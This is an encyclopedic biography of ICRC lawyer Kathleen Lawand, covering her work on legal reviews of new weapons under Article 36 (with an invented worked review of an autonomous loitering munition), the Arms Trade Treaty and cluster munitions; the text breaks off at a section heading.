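# Kathleen Lawand: humanitarian lawyer and head of the Red Cross Arms Unit, 2012 to 2020

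## Legal training and career

Kathleen Lawand is a Québec-trained lawyer who works on international humanitarian law (IHL), the body of rules that limits how parties fight armed conflicts and protects people who do not, or no longer, take part in them. She spent 24 years with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that assists victims of armed conflict and promotes IHL. From 2012 to 2020 she headed its Arms Unit, which develops and presents the ICRC's legal and policy positions on weapons.

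Her term there coincided with the first international talks on autonomous weapons, which the ICRC defines as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, and later set up a Group of Governmental Experts to do so. Lawand led the ICRC's representation at the group's meetings, according to *Ms Kathleen Lawand*, a profile from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, where she is a fellow. She was also the principal author of a 2006 guide to checking whether a new weapon is lawful. However, the Arms Unit issued most of its work in the ICRC's name, and it is often hard to separate her contribution to a given position from her colleagues'.

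### Why the ICRC has a voice in treaty talks

The ICRC was founded in 1863 and originated the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war. It describes itself as an impartial, neutral and independent organisation that protects and assists victims of armed conflict and other violence. It also tries to prevent suffering by promoting and strengthening humanitarian law. An office for weapons law is part of this preventive work.

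Because the ICRC is not a state, it cannot vote at a treaty conference or become a party to a weapons treaty. It does have a legal mandate, which UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, traces on its website to two sources. The Geneva Conventions give the ICRC particular tasks during armed conflicts, such as visiting prisoners, organising relief and reuniting separated families. Its statutes encourage similar work in internal violence that the Conventions do not cover. The statutes come from the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which meets every four years. States party to the Geneva Conventions take part in that conference, so the governments an ICRC delegate addresses have helped define the organisation's role.

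Lawand explained in the ICRC interview *Internal conflicts or other situations of violence* that the organisation's legal view on whether fighting counts as an armed conflict does not bind states. But its mandate and historic role in developing IHL give that view particular weight, she said, and states must consider it in good faith. The ICRC's opinions on weapons are not binding either, and their influence also depends on whether governments find them persuasive.

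### Training and first posts

Lawand has been a member of the Québec Bar since 1990, according to the University of Geneva's *Ms Kathleen LAWAND*, a short biography for a course on global health diplomacy. In 1995 she received a master's degree (LL.M.) with distinction from the London School of Economics in public international law, the law that governs relations between states.

Before joining the ICRC, she held legal positions at the UN High Commissioner for Refugees and the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia, the UN court that tried people for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars. She also held a legal position at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty banning those weapons. All three posts were before 2000, but neither her GCSP profile nor *Kathleen Lawand*, her contributor page on the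 ICRC's law and policy blog, gives exact years. The ICRC page summarises this period as work in disarmament, international criminal law and refugee law. The chemical weapons post is the most clearly related to her later work, since the Convention is among the treaties on which she later represented the ICRC.

Lawand may have written an article on the right of Palestinians to return, published in the October 1996 issue of the *International Journal of Refugee Law*. BADIL (2021), a Palestinian organisation that works on refugee rights, attributes it to a Kathleen Lawand. The field also fits, but none of the three profiles mentions the article, and her authorship remains unconfirmed.

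### From field posts to legal adviser

Lawand joined the ICRC in 2000 and served in legal and protection roles in India, West Africa and Afghanistan. The ICRC uses "protection" to mean work such as visiting detainees and pressing the parties to a conflict to respect the people in their power. The contributor page also lists "Iraq support", without specifying whether she worked in Iraq. Neither profile dates these assignments.

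Lawand was working in the Arms Unit by 2006, six years before she took charge of it. The title page of *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) lists her as principal author and the other two as contributors, all three as members of the "Arms Unit, Legal Division". The guide's cover calls the unit the Mines-Arms Unit. The Legal Division is the part of the ICRC that upholds, interprets and helps to develop IHL.

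Her last post before that promotion was head of the legal advisers to operations, who serve ICRC staff in countries at war. A legal associate who worked in the unit said on the ICRC's law and policy blog that the advisers gave colleagues practical advice on their dialogue with states, militaries and armed groups, and decided whether a given outbreak of violence was legally an armed conflict. The post was a senior one. Cordula Droege, whom the ICRC (2018) presents as its chief legal officer and head of the Legal Division, had also held it earlier in her career.

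The interview on internal conflicts introduces Lawand as the unit's "outgoing head", so it dates from the end of her time in this post. It is undated, but it treats the fighting that broke out in northern Mali in early 2012 as recent, which fits her move to the Arms Unit that year. It is also a good record of how she explains the law.

According to Lawand, fighting inside a country becomes a non-international armed conflict when it meets two tests. First, the armed group must have a minimum degree of organisation. Lawyers consider its chain of command, its capacity to transmit and enforce orders, its ability to plan coordinated operations, and its means of recruiting, training and equipping fighters. Second, the violence must reach a minimum intensity. Lawyers consider the length and gravity of the clashes, the weapons and forces used, the number of people taking part, and the casualties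 and damage. A riot or an isolated act of terrorism does not meet these tests. The group's motives are irrelevant, and "civil war" has no legal meaning as such.

Whether violence counts as a war matters because international humanitarian law (IHL) permits far more force against lawful targets than the law that governs a riot. A government that treated a protest as a war could claim a right to kill that it does not have. Denying that a war exists would let the parties evade duties that IHL imposes on both of them, including the duty to collect and care for wounded enemies.

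Lawand also said that the ICRC makes its own assessment, preferably from first-hand information that its field delegations collect. It normally tells the parties its conclusion in confidence, to open a dialogue about how they are respecting the law, and goes public later. In exceptional cases it delays even telling the parties, for instance when reaching people in urgent need has to come first.

### The rules that any weapon has to meet

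In the same interview, Lawand listed the main rules for parties conducting hostilities. The rules apply equally to rifles and autonomous weapons, and lawyers usually group them under three headings.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. It prohibits direct attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, which strike military targets and civilians without distinguishing between them. For example, gunners may shell an enemy artillery battery, but not the market down the road, or the town at large in the hope of hitting the battery.

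*Proportionality* limits attacks on lawful targets. An attack is unlawful if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Bombing an apartment block full of families to kill a single sentry on its roof would break this rule, even though the sentry is a lawful target.

*Precautions* are the feasible steps a party must take when planning and carrying out an attack to avoid civilian casualties as far as possible. For example, a commander who can destroy an arms factory just as well at night, when its civilian workers have gone home, should not strike at midday.

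Each party must keep these rules even if its enemy breaks them, as Lawand insisted. Two of the three rules also require judgements about a particular place and moment, such as how many civilians are in the building now or whether waiting an hour would spare them. Much of the later argument about autonomous weapons concerns how anyone can make such judgements when the weapon, rather than its user, selects the target.

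### Head of the Arms Unit, 2012 to 2020

As head of the unit, Lawand oversaw the drafting and promotion of the ICRC's positions on what the GCSP calls "weapons of humanitarian concern". To draft a position, the unit establishes what a weapon does, what existing law requires of its users, and whether new rules are needed. It then presents its conclusions to governments, largely in meetings. Lawand led the ICRC's team at the negotiations of the Arms Trade Treaty and, later, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and at the expert meetings on autonomous weapons.

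Her University of Geneva biography says she also worked on the conventions on anti-personnel mines and chemical weapons, and on the political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. It describes her negotiations as involving evidence of how weapons affect people's health. The GCSP profile is more exact about the declaration, stating that she led the ICRC's part in the consultations "working towards" one. States adopted the text in 2022, after she had left the unit.

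The ICRC added artificial intelligence to its published agenda during her term. In a report on the current challenges to IHL, the ICRC (2019) listed the use of AI in warfare, sieges and the protection of people with disabilities among the topics that earlier reports in the series had not addressed. The report presents the position of the whole institution, and the passage introducing these topics does not credit Lawand or her unit with adding them.

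Lawand left the Arms Unit in 2020. Her successor was apparently Laurent Gisel, an ICRC lawyer. The Org's *Laurent Gisel*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, lists him as head of an "Arms & Conduct of Hostilities Unit" since that year. If the directory is right, the unit's title now also covers the general rules on how parties fight.

### Negotiating within the Red Cross

From 2021 to 2023, Lawand led negotiations for the ICRC on a global agreement about who coordinates the response when several parts of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement want to help in the same emergency. The Movement consists of the ICRC, the national societies (the German Red Cross, for example) and their federation, the IFRC, which works mainly in disaster relief. Lawand also oversaw the strategy for putting the agreement into practice.

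The result was the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Movement Coordination for Collective Impact Agreement* (2022), also known as the Seville Agreement 2.0. It replaced a 1997 agreement and supplementary measures from 2005, according to the IFRC's *Seville Agreement 2.0*. The national society of the affected country acts as "convener" of the collective response. The ICRC joins it as "co-convener" in armed conflicts and internal strife, and the IFRC does so in disasters. Together they coordinate the other components at three levels. Leaders set the strategy, operational managers turn it into plans, and technical staff carry out the plans in their own fields.

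When an earthquake strikes a country at peace, the national society convenes the response with the IFRC. If an armed conflict then breaks out, the ICRC takes over as co-convener. It maintains contact with all the parties to the fighting, supports a security framework for the other components and gives guidance on IHL. But if an earthquake strikes a country where the ICRC is already co-convener because of a war, the role does not pass automatically to the IFRC, and the three organisations agree among themselves how to cooperate.

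The political scientist David Forsythe attributes the agreement's emphasis on national societies to some weariness with Western-based and Western-funded organisations such as the ICRC. In *The Red Cross Movement* (2024), he concludes that the ICRC still managed to protect its traditional roles, and the rule on handing over to the ICRC when war breaks out supports that reading. Lawand can claim part of the credit on the ICRC's side, though many others shaped the text. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement adopted the agreement by resolution in June 2022. The resolution names a drafting group with members from the Nigerian and German Red Cross, the IFRC and the ICRC, and refers to consultations with all national societies and with an advisory group of fifteen of them.

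### Consultant and fellow

Lawand spent 24 years with the ICRC, which, counted from 2000, suggests that she left in about 2024. She has since worked from Geneva as a senior consultant on global issues and multilateral processes for international organisations, governments and non-governmental organisations. She is also an Executive-in-Residence Fellow at the GCSP, a foundation that trains diplomats, officials and military officers. According to her University of Geneva biography, she has taught on the university's Global Health Diplomacy Course, but the biography does not give her subject or dates.

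The same biography says she advised the World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF) on the negotiation of a treaty against plastic pollution. The subject was outside the law of war, but as in her earlier work, an organisation without a vote was trying to influence a text that governments would have to accept. After the second round of talks, WWF's *A beautiful future awaits but only if we deliver an ambitious treaty* reported that most governments shared its aims. WWF wanted binding rules covering the full life cycle of plastic and global bans on high-risk and unnecessary materials, including single-use products.

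Agreement has been harder to reach than that report suggested. Delegates from 183 nations met in Geneva in August 2025 and adjourned after nearly two weeks without a treaty, according to Stockholm University's *When science meets politics* (2025). In a July 2026 legal brief for negotiators, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN, 2026) described a 20-month pause in substantive negotiations, which would bring governments back to the text in about April 2027.

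## The 2006 guide to checking whether new weapons are lawful

The work most clearly Lawand's own is *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), a manual that explains how governments can check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make this check. The ICRC issued the guide in January 2006 and revised it in November. In December its journal, the *International Review of the Red Cross*, reprinted the text with a companion article by Lawand. Lawyers still rely on the guide. Russell Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites it under her name at nearly every stage of his analysis.

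Two meetings prompted the guide. In January 2001 the ICRC gathered experts near Vevey, Switzerland, to discuss weapons reviews and its SIrUS Project, which sought medical criteria for the "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" that the law forbids. A year later Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey (2002), in *New wars, new weapons?*, called for careful scrutiny of new weapons as sophisticated arms were becoming easier to obtain. Coupland later contributed to the guide. In December 2003 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent agreed by consensus that all new weapons should undergo "rigorous and multidisciplinary review". It also urged particular scrutiny of weapons with health effects unfamiliar to medical staff. Experts from ten governments commented on drafts of the guide, so the final text is not Lawand's alone.

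### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 applies when a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international rule that binds that state. The state should not adopt a weapon whose use would always be unlawful, and should restrict the use of one that would sometimes be unlawful. The reviewer considers only the normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

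The article does not define its terms, specify who should carry out the review or set out a procedure. Lawand argued that it still implies, at a minimum, a formal, standing procedure that other parties to the Protocol may ask about. Buchan interprets it more loosely and thinks an ad hoc committee, a single official or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser can carry out the review, as long as the reviewer has the necessary expertise. He doubts that a commander would have that expertise for a complex AI system.

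### The legal questions, in order

The reviewer first decides whether a weapon needs review, and Lawand defined the scope broadly. It includes "non-lethal" weapons, weapons bought off the shelf, and old designs that a state is acquiring for the first time. A weapon needs a new review if a modification alters its function, and may need one if the state joins a new treaty. The review also covers how forces intend to use the weapon, because they could use a lawful weapon in an unlawful way.

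A "means" of warfare can be something other than a weapon. Buchan adopts a definition that includes any equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. He therefore concludes that Lavender and Gospel, AI systems that Israel has used to suggest people and buildings in Gaza as targets, require review even though humans make the final decisions. Software that only helps an aircraft navigate does not need review. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a tool like Lavender unless the tool is part of a weapon system.

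Next, the reviewer looks for a rule against that kind of weapon. Lawand listed treaties from the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on small explosive projectiles to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. She also listed the prohibitions in customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and can bind a state that has not signed the treaty. These lists include poison, chemical weapons, blinding lasers and bullets that flatten in the body. Since a treaty binds only its parties, two states can review the same landmine and correctly reach opposite conclusions. Britain and Norway also consider rules they expect to come into force, which helps them avoid paying for a weapon they would soon have to give up.

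If no specific ban applies, the weapon must still satisfy the general rules. It must not be of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering to combatants. It must not be indiscriminate by nature, meaning its users must be able to direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. States party to the Protocol must also avoid weapons that they expect to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

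Proportionality is harder to assess before anyone has planned an attack. Lawand's solution was to ask what a reviewer can foresee from the weapon's characteristics. For example, a bomb with a very wide destructive radius will be difficult to use lawfully against a target among civilians. The reviewer can approve the bomb with a condition limiting such use, which the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement.

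The last consideration is the Martens clause, which protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty applies. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology. Lawand treated it as a separate test, which a weapon outside the existing rules would fail if it inherently contravened either standard.

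Buchan disagrees, arguing that state practice supports using the clause to interpret other rules but not as a separate ground for rejecting a weapon. The United States took a similar position in 2015, when it told a meeting on autonomous weapons that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. Even on Lawand's reading, the clause would rarely decide a case, since the general rules already apply to every weapon. It could matter for a weapon that hits its targets accurately and causes familiar wounds, but selects people to attack without human involvement. Buchan accepts that the broader reading would severely constrain such weapons.

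### Evidence, reviewers and records

Lawyers cannot answer these questions from a description of the weapon alone. Lawand asked for three kinds of evidence:

- **Technical:** the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and whether users can limit its effects in space and time.
- **Medical:** the expected size of wounds and the likely death rate. For an unfamiliar mechanism of injury, reviewers also need to know whether it causes permanent physical or psychological changes, and whether an ordinary field hospital could treat the victims.
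- **Environmental:** the extent of the damage, how long it would last, whether anyone could reverse it, and how it would affect civilians.

Reviewers need help from doctors, engineers and environmental scientists, and they need the authority to order further tests. In 2006 only six states had given the ICRC the documents that set up their review procedures. According to the guide's notes, four of them used committees.

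| State | Document | Who carries out the review |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Defence instruction, 2005 | Head of the defence force's legal service |
| Belgium | Defence staff order, 2002 | Committee advising the head of defence |
| Netherlands | Ministerial directive, 1978 | Committee |
| Norway | Ministry directive, 2003 | Committee advising the chief of defence |
| Sweden | Government ordinance, 1994 | Delegation appointed by the government |
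| United States | Defence Department instruction, 1974 | Senior lawyer of the service acquiring the weapon |

France and Britain told the ICRC that they also carried out reviews, but did not share their instructions. Germany had commissioned a manual on the subject.

Lawand recommended that states start the review at the design stage and repeat it as the weapon develops, always before signing a production or purchase contract. Early reviews save money, and later ones can take account of test results or a change in the intended use. A state buying a weapon must conduct its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's approval.

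She also thought it hard to justify treating a review's result as mere advice. If the reviewers find that the law prohibits a weapon, the state should stop developing or buying it. The reviewers can also demand design changes or approve the weapon with limits on its use. Lawand advised keeping an archive so that decisions remain consistent, but left each state to decide who may read it.

### States outside the Protocol, and reviews in private

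Lawand wrote that the duty to review arguably extends to states that have not joined the Protocol. No state may use an unlawful weapon, so a state that takes this prohibition seriously has to find out whether its new weapons are lawful. She pointed out that Sweden and the United States had set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed.

This is a strong argument for reviewing weapons, but a weaker one for a legal duty to do so. A government that skipped the review but bought only lawful weapons would not have broken the ban on using unlawful ones. The American example does not establish a duty either, because, as Buchan reports, the United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel, another non-party, calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them obligatory.

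Buchan finds a better basis in the duty to "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law, found in Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions and in customary law. He argues that a state cannot fulfil this duty without checking weapons before it fields them. But the resulting duty to review weapons is narrower than Article 36. It does not require a review while engineers are still studying an idea, and it covers only humanitarian law, whereas Article 36 also covers human rights and environmental law. Lawand's conclusion therefore holds for a final check before use, but not for the full procedure she described.

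A different objection is that, in states that do have reviews, the government that wants the weapon also judges it, usually in private. Lawand addressed part of the problem by insisting on impartial reviewers and expertise from outside the defence ministry. She also noted that public access laws applied to the decisions in at least four of the six states, with exceptions for national security, and that most American reports were unclassified. But Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings, and parties to the Protocol need only tell one another about their procedures.

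Buchan acknowledges that this secrecy leads to uneven reviews and to doubts about whether some states conduct them at all. Reviews can still help the state itself, since its lawyers may catch an unlawful weapon before anyone pays for or uses it. They do much less to reassure others, because a foreign government can learn that a committee exists and who sits on it, but usually not why it approved a particular missile.

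### A worked review of a loitering munition

In this invented example, an army wants to buy a loitering munition, a small drone with a built-in warhead. A soldier launches it towards a chosen area, where it circles for up to an hour. Without anyone approving the individual strike, it dives on any vehicle whose shape and radar signal match a stored profile of the enemy's mobile air-defence radars.

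The munition is a weapon, and the review has to include its sensor and software because it cannot attack without them. It is new to this army, even if others have used it for years. The warhead contains ordinary explosive and metal fragments that show up on an X-ray, so no specific ban applies. Surgeons know how to treat the wounds it causes, and its charge is too small to cause widespread, long-term environmental damage, so the munition passes the review so far.

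The first difficulty is the ban on indiscriminate weapons. Suppose that in desert trials 99 of every 100 strikes hit a real radar vehicle, but in streets full of lorries and fire engines only 85 do. Under the test in the ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), forces must be able to use the weapon lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances. If the army expects to fight in cities, the reviewers have good reason to reject this version. If it wants the munition only for the desert, they could approve it on condition that no civilians are in the area, that each flight lasts at most 20 minutes, and that an operator can call off the attack. The result depends on how the army plans to use the weapon, which is why Lawand insisted on reviewing a weapon together with its method of use.

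Proportionality and precautions must also be assessed. For example, a family might park beside a radar vehicle ten minutes after launch. Lawand left such judgements mainly to commanders, case by case, but here the commander does not know which vehicle the munition will strike. The ICRC concludes that the commander must assess every possible strike before launch, over the whole area and period. The time limit in the example makes that assessment more realistic. Brill Nijhoff's *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a book on Article 36, proposes that the review itself cover targeting rules as well as weapons law.

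Now suppose the munition recognises vehicles with a neural network, a program whose developers cannot always explain its outputs. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, even excellent results in the desert may be due more to luck than to judgement. The network might have learned to recognise the background in the trial photographs instead of the radar. An enemy could also alter the appearance of a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle. The reviewers can learn little about either case from the 99 per cent figure.

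If the software continues to learn after delivery, the army may use a weapon that behaves differently from the one its lawyers approved. Lawand's rule on modified weapons already covers this in principle. The ICRC applies the rule directly, requiring a new review whenever learning changes how a system selects or attacks targets. Nobody can do that review during a 20-minute flight, so the reviewers in this example should require the army to lock the software before launch.

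The ICRC considers a system indiscriminate by nature if its opacity prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output. Buchan would first consider strict conditions, such as defensive use only or constant human control, and prohibit the weapon if these were impossible or inadequate. His approach seems closer to the wording of Article 36, which covers weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances. An opaque program can still be predictable if engineers have tested it thoroughly in the conditions where the army will use it. But war often produces untested conditions, and in those the ICRC's stricter view is easier to defend.

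### The missing update

The guide does not discuss autonomous weapons or AI. Lawand observed in 2016 that the debate on autonomous weapons had revived interest in legal reviews, and the ICRC later set out to revise the guide. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), an article on an Australian policy site, reported that an update was coming and would address the growing complexity and cost of reviews. The ICRC also brought together representatives of 13 countries in Australia in late 2018 for a three-day seminar on Article 36 and new weapons.

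The update does not appear to have come out. The ICRC's web page for *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* still presents the 2006 text, and Buchan's 2026 article cites that edition. The closest substitute is the review section of the ICRC's 2026 position paper, where the ICRC says an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable enough for a reviewer to anticipate how it will operate. The ICRC also maintains that even rigorous reviews cannot replace new international limits, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons.

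Australia published its own guide in 2024, which Buchan notes extends the review of autonomous weapons from their inception through their time in service. He considers continuous review unnecessary and would require a new review only after a material change. Few countries, though, are known to review new weapons at all. The Strategist put the number at fewer than 20 in 2019, and Buchan still uses that figure in 2026, although more than 170 states are party to the Protocol.

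## Work on the arms trade, cluster munitions and other weapons treaties

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) of 2013 covers the weapons a state sends to others, from tanks, warships and missiles to rifles and their ammunition, whereas an Article 36 review covers those it acquires for its own forces. A rifle that passes every legal review can still end up with soldiers who shoot prisoners. The ATT does not ban any type of weapon, but it sets conditions intended to prevent such transfers. Lawand's role in this treaty is better documented than her role in the others.

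### Two failed conferences and a vote

States began discussing an arms trade treaty at the UN in 2006. Reaching Critical Will's *Arms Trade Treaty* lists four preparatory meetings. States then met in New York from 2 to 27 July 2012 to negotiate the text. The conference worked by consensus, so a few governments could block the result, and it ended without a treaty.

Peter Herby, who contributed to Lawand's 2006 guide, still headed the Arms Unit in late July 2012, when he commented on the failure in the ICRC video report *Arms trade treaty*. After the parties to the mine ban convention met in Geneva on 3–7 December, Lawand explained the outcome as head of the unit in the ICRC's *Every landmine in the ground is a threat to civilians*. She therefore took over between late July and December 2012. According to the GCSP profile, she led the ICRC's representation in the ATT negotiations. As head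 of the unit, she could have done so only at the final conference, in March 2013.

The July talks had stuck on what a government must do once it finds that a buyer may well misuse the weapons. Acheson (2012), in *Rule of law or rule of "interests"?*, described a "battle" over whether a substantial risk should lead automatically to refusal. The chair's text contained only a presumption of refusal. The ICRC's statement to the conference, *Arms Trade Treaty* (2012), objected that nobody had specified what could override this presumption, so governments might apply it arbitrarily. The ICRC accepted that an exporter could reduce the risk, for instance by training the buyer's troops or securing its stocks, but said the exporter had to take these steps before approving the sale and could not justify the sale by promising to take them later.

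In February 2013 the ICRC gathered legal and political experts to discuss the draft, and it sent its own analysis to Peter Woolcott, the Australian diplomat who would preside over the final conference. A version of the analysis dated 12 March, ICRC (2013), has no named author, although Lawand headed the unit by then.

The final conference also ended without consensus on 28 March, when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Woolcott told delegates that "the treaty is coming". In the ICRC's *Arms trade treaty important for humanity* (2013), Lawand said that civilians would continue to suffer as long as no international controls existed. She was encouraged that the vast majority of states that spoke had stressed the humanitarian purpose of controls.

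Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority to adopt it, and won the vote five days later, on 2 April. Peru's delegate worried that "major players" had abstained and might never join (UN General Assembly, 2013). The treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014.

### How Articles 6 and 7 work

Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a government that receives a request to export arms has to apply two articles in order. The first, Article 6, requires it to refuse if the transfer would violate a UN arms embargo or another treaty obligation. It must also refuse if it knows that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. No military or commercial advantage can justify an exception.

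If Article 6 does not settle the matter, Article 7 requires a risk assessment:

1. The exporter assesses whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. It also assesses whether anyone could use them to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or transnational organised crime. It must take account of the risk of gender-based violence, a criterion that 100 delegations had supported, according to Iceland.
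2. It considers measures that could reduce the risk.
3. If an "overriding risk" of any of the negative consequences remains, it must refuse.

Article 6 also applies to other transfers, such as transit through a state's territory, but the risk assessment covers only exports.

In its March analysis, the ICRC had criticised several parts of the July draft, including the range of weapons and activities it covered. Three of the objections concerned phrases in the provisions that became Articles 6 and 7, and the adopted text changed two of those phrases.

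| Issue | July 2012 draft | ICRC proposal | Adopted treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the ban on arming war criminals applies | The transfer is "for the purpose of" facilitating the crimes | The state knows the arms will serve the crimes | The state knows the arms would serve the crimes |
| War crimes covered | Grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and serious violations of their common Article 3 | All war crimes | Grave breaches, attacks on civilians, and other war crimes defined in treaties the state has joined |
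| Risk that requires refusal of an export | Overriding | Substantial | Overriding |

The ICRC had called the "purpose" wording inoperable, since no government would admit to sending arms to facilitate a massacre. The old list of war crimes was almost as serious a flaw. It covered mainly crimes against people in an enemy's power, such as the murder of prisoners, and left out deliberate attacks on civilians, which armies typically carry out with conventional weapons. The new list still applies unevenly. Switzerland told the Assembly that the list includes the crimes in the statute of the International Criminal Court only for states that have joined it.

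These changes brought the treaty close to the ICRC's proposals. Other delegations had also wanted them, so the resemblance by itself does not show how much the ICRC, let alone Lawand, influenced the text.

### "Clear risk" and "overriding risk"

The ICRC did not get the wording it wanted in the third phrase. It had long wanted states to refuse a transfer whenever there was a clear risk that the recipient would use the weapons to commit war crimes. It feared that the word "overriding" would let a government weigh this risk against other interests.

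Suppose a government wants to sell 10,000 mortar shells to a neighbouring country's army, which is fighting an armed group. UN investigators have found that one of the army's ten brigades deliberately shelled villages last year. The buyer promises to keep the new shells away from that brigade, but all ten brigades get their ammunition from the same depots.

Article 6 does not prohibit the sale, because there is no embargo and the exporter does not know that these particular shells would hit villages. It would prohibit the sale if the order named the offending brigade as the recipient and the exporter knew that the brigade intended to fire the shells at more villages.

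Under Article 7, the exporter's officials consider sending inspectors twice a year. They decide that inspections would do little while the brigades share depots, and that a clear risk of war crimes remains. Under the ICRC's test, the government must refuse. It could reconsider if the buyer first built a separate depot and the exporter checked that it worked.

Under the "overriding" test, a minister could accept the officials' findings and still approve the sale, arguing that without the shells the army would lose and the armed group would then kill far more civilians. Refusing arms can indeed lead to deaths, but the government making the judgement is also the seller, and a seller can nearly always claim that its customer contributes to stability.

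Some governments rejected this reading as soon as they had adopted the treaty. New Zealand said it would interpret "overriding" as "substantial". Liechtenstein argued that the other language versions, which are equally authentic, rule out any weighing. It noted that the Spanish text refers to a "manifest" risk and the Russian, as far as its delegation knew, to a "significant" one. It also cited the French, which it translated as "preponderant", but this does little to support its argument because a preponderant risk also seems to be one that outweighs something else.

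*Arms trade treaty* (Beerli, 2013), a speech given by the ICRC's then vice-president at the signing ceremony in June 2013, used the treaty's own word, "overriding". The ICRC has since returned to its original test. In August 2026 its current vice-president told the parties that they must not transfer arms where there is a clear risk of violations. The treaty's humanitarian purpose supports this reading, but the English wording leaves room for a government that prefers to weigh the risk against other considerations.

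Even the clear-risk test depends on honest officials. The ICRC acknowledged in July 2012 that governments may differ about when a substantial risk exists, but it demanded that they not go ahead with a transfer once they had found such a risk.

### Cluster munitions and joint operations

A cluster munition opens and scatters small explosives, sometimes hundreds, over a wide area. Many fail to explode and remain on the ground, where they can kill people years later. In its 2006 conflict with Hezbollah, Israel fired up to 4 million of these bomblets into Lebanon, according to Riordan's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Many thousands did not explode, and the effects on farms, schools and markets persuaded many governments that a treaty was needed. States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM), which bans the weapon, in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

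Lawand does not seem to have played a leading part in those negotiations. In *Unacceptable Harm*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, Borrie (2009) identifies Herby, the lawyer Louis Maresca and the technical adviser Dominique Loye as the ICRC's working-level representatives on the issue. Lawand appears in neither the index nor the acknowledgements. Borrie had worked in the Mines-Arms Unit and drew on more than 90 recorded interviews, so he is unlikely to have overlooked a central figure. She may still have advised colleagues inside the organisation.

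One of the hardest disputes concerned joint operations. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM) forbids its parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what it prohibits, but several of them expected to fight alongside the United States, which was not joining. At a conference in Wellington in February 2008, Australia and eleven other states argued that their officers could not leave the room every time an allied headquarters planned an operation. Troops who call for air support ask for an effect, such as stopping an advance, and do not choose the bomb. These states feared that their soldiers could be prosecuted.

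Norway replied that armed forces were already solving most such problems in practice, and the ICRC supported some of its arguments. Borrie thought the legal debate had a simpler motive: the ban was a problem for the United States, and its allies felt they had to accommodate it.

The compromise, Article 21, lets parties take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. In return, parties must encourage those states to join and make their best efforts to discourage them from using the weapon. Parties still may not use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is exclusively the requesting party's.

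This leaves much unsettled, such as whether a party may let an ally store cluster munitions at a base on its territory. In *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a paper dated 12 September 2012 for the third meeting of states parties, the ICRC expressed concern about national laws that turned Article 21 into a broad exemption. New Zealand's law protects soldiers from prosecution for "merely" taking part in joint operations, and Ireland described its exception as covering unintended or remote assistance. Some other states had adopted or were considering laws that could let their forces transport cluster munitions for an ally or train others to use them.

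The ICRC considered both activities inconsistent with the convention, along with allowing foreign stockpiles on a party's territory and specifically requesting or ordering the use of the weapon. It argued that states must read Article 21 as a whole, including the duty to make their best efforts to discourage the use of the weapon, which is hard to reconcile with training an ally's crews to fire it.

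The ICRC's reading fits the reason for the exception in Article 21 better, although the wording supports an argument for the other side. The article permits cooperation "notwithstanding" the general bans and then lists what remains forbidden, and training an ally is not on that list. Riordan, who chaired the Wellington consultations on the issue, explains that forces in need of support can seldom choose the weapons that will save them. That reasoning applies to a platoon under fire but not to a government deciding whether to lend an ally a warehouse, because the government has time to refuse.

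The paper cannot be credited to Lawand because it has no named author and dates from the months in which she replaced Herby. She oversaw the unit's work on cluster munitions from then until 2020, but others sometimes spoke publicly for the ICRC on the subject. At the ninth meeting of states parties, for example, the ICRC's vice-president, Carbonnier, gave the statement published in *Cluster munitions*.

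### Nuclear weapons and explosive weapons in towns

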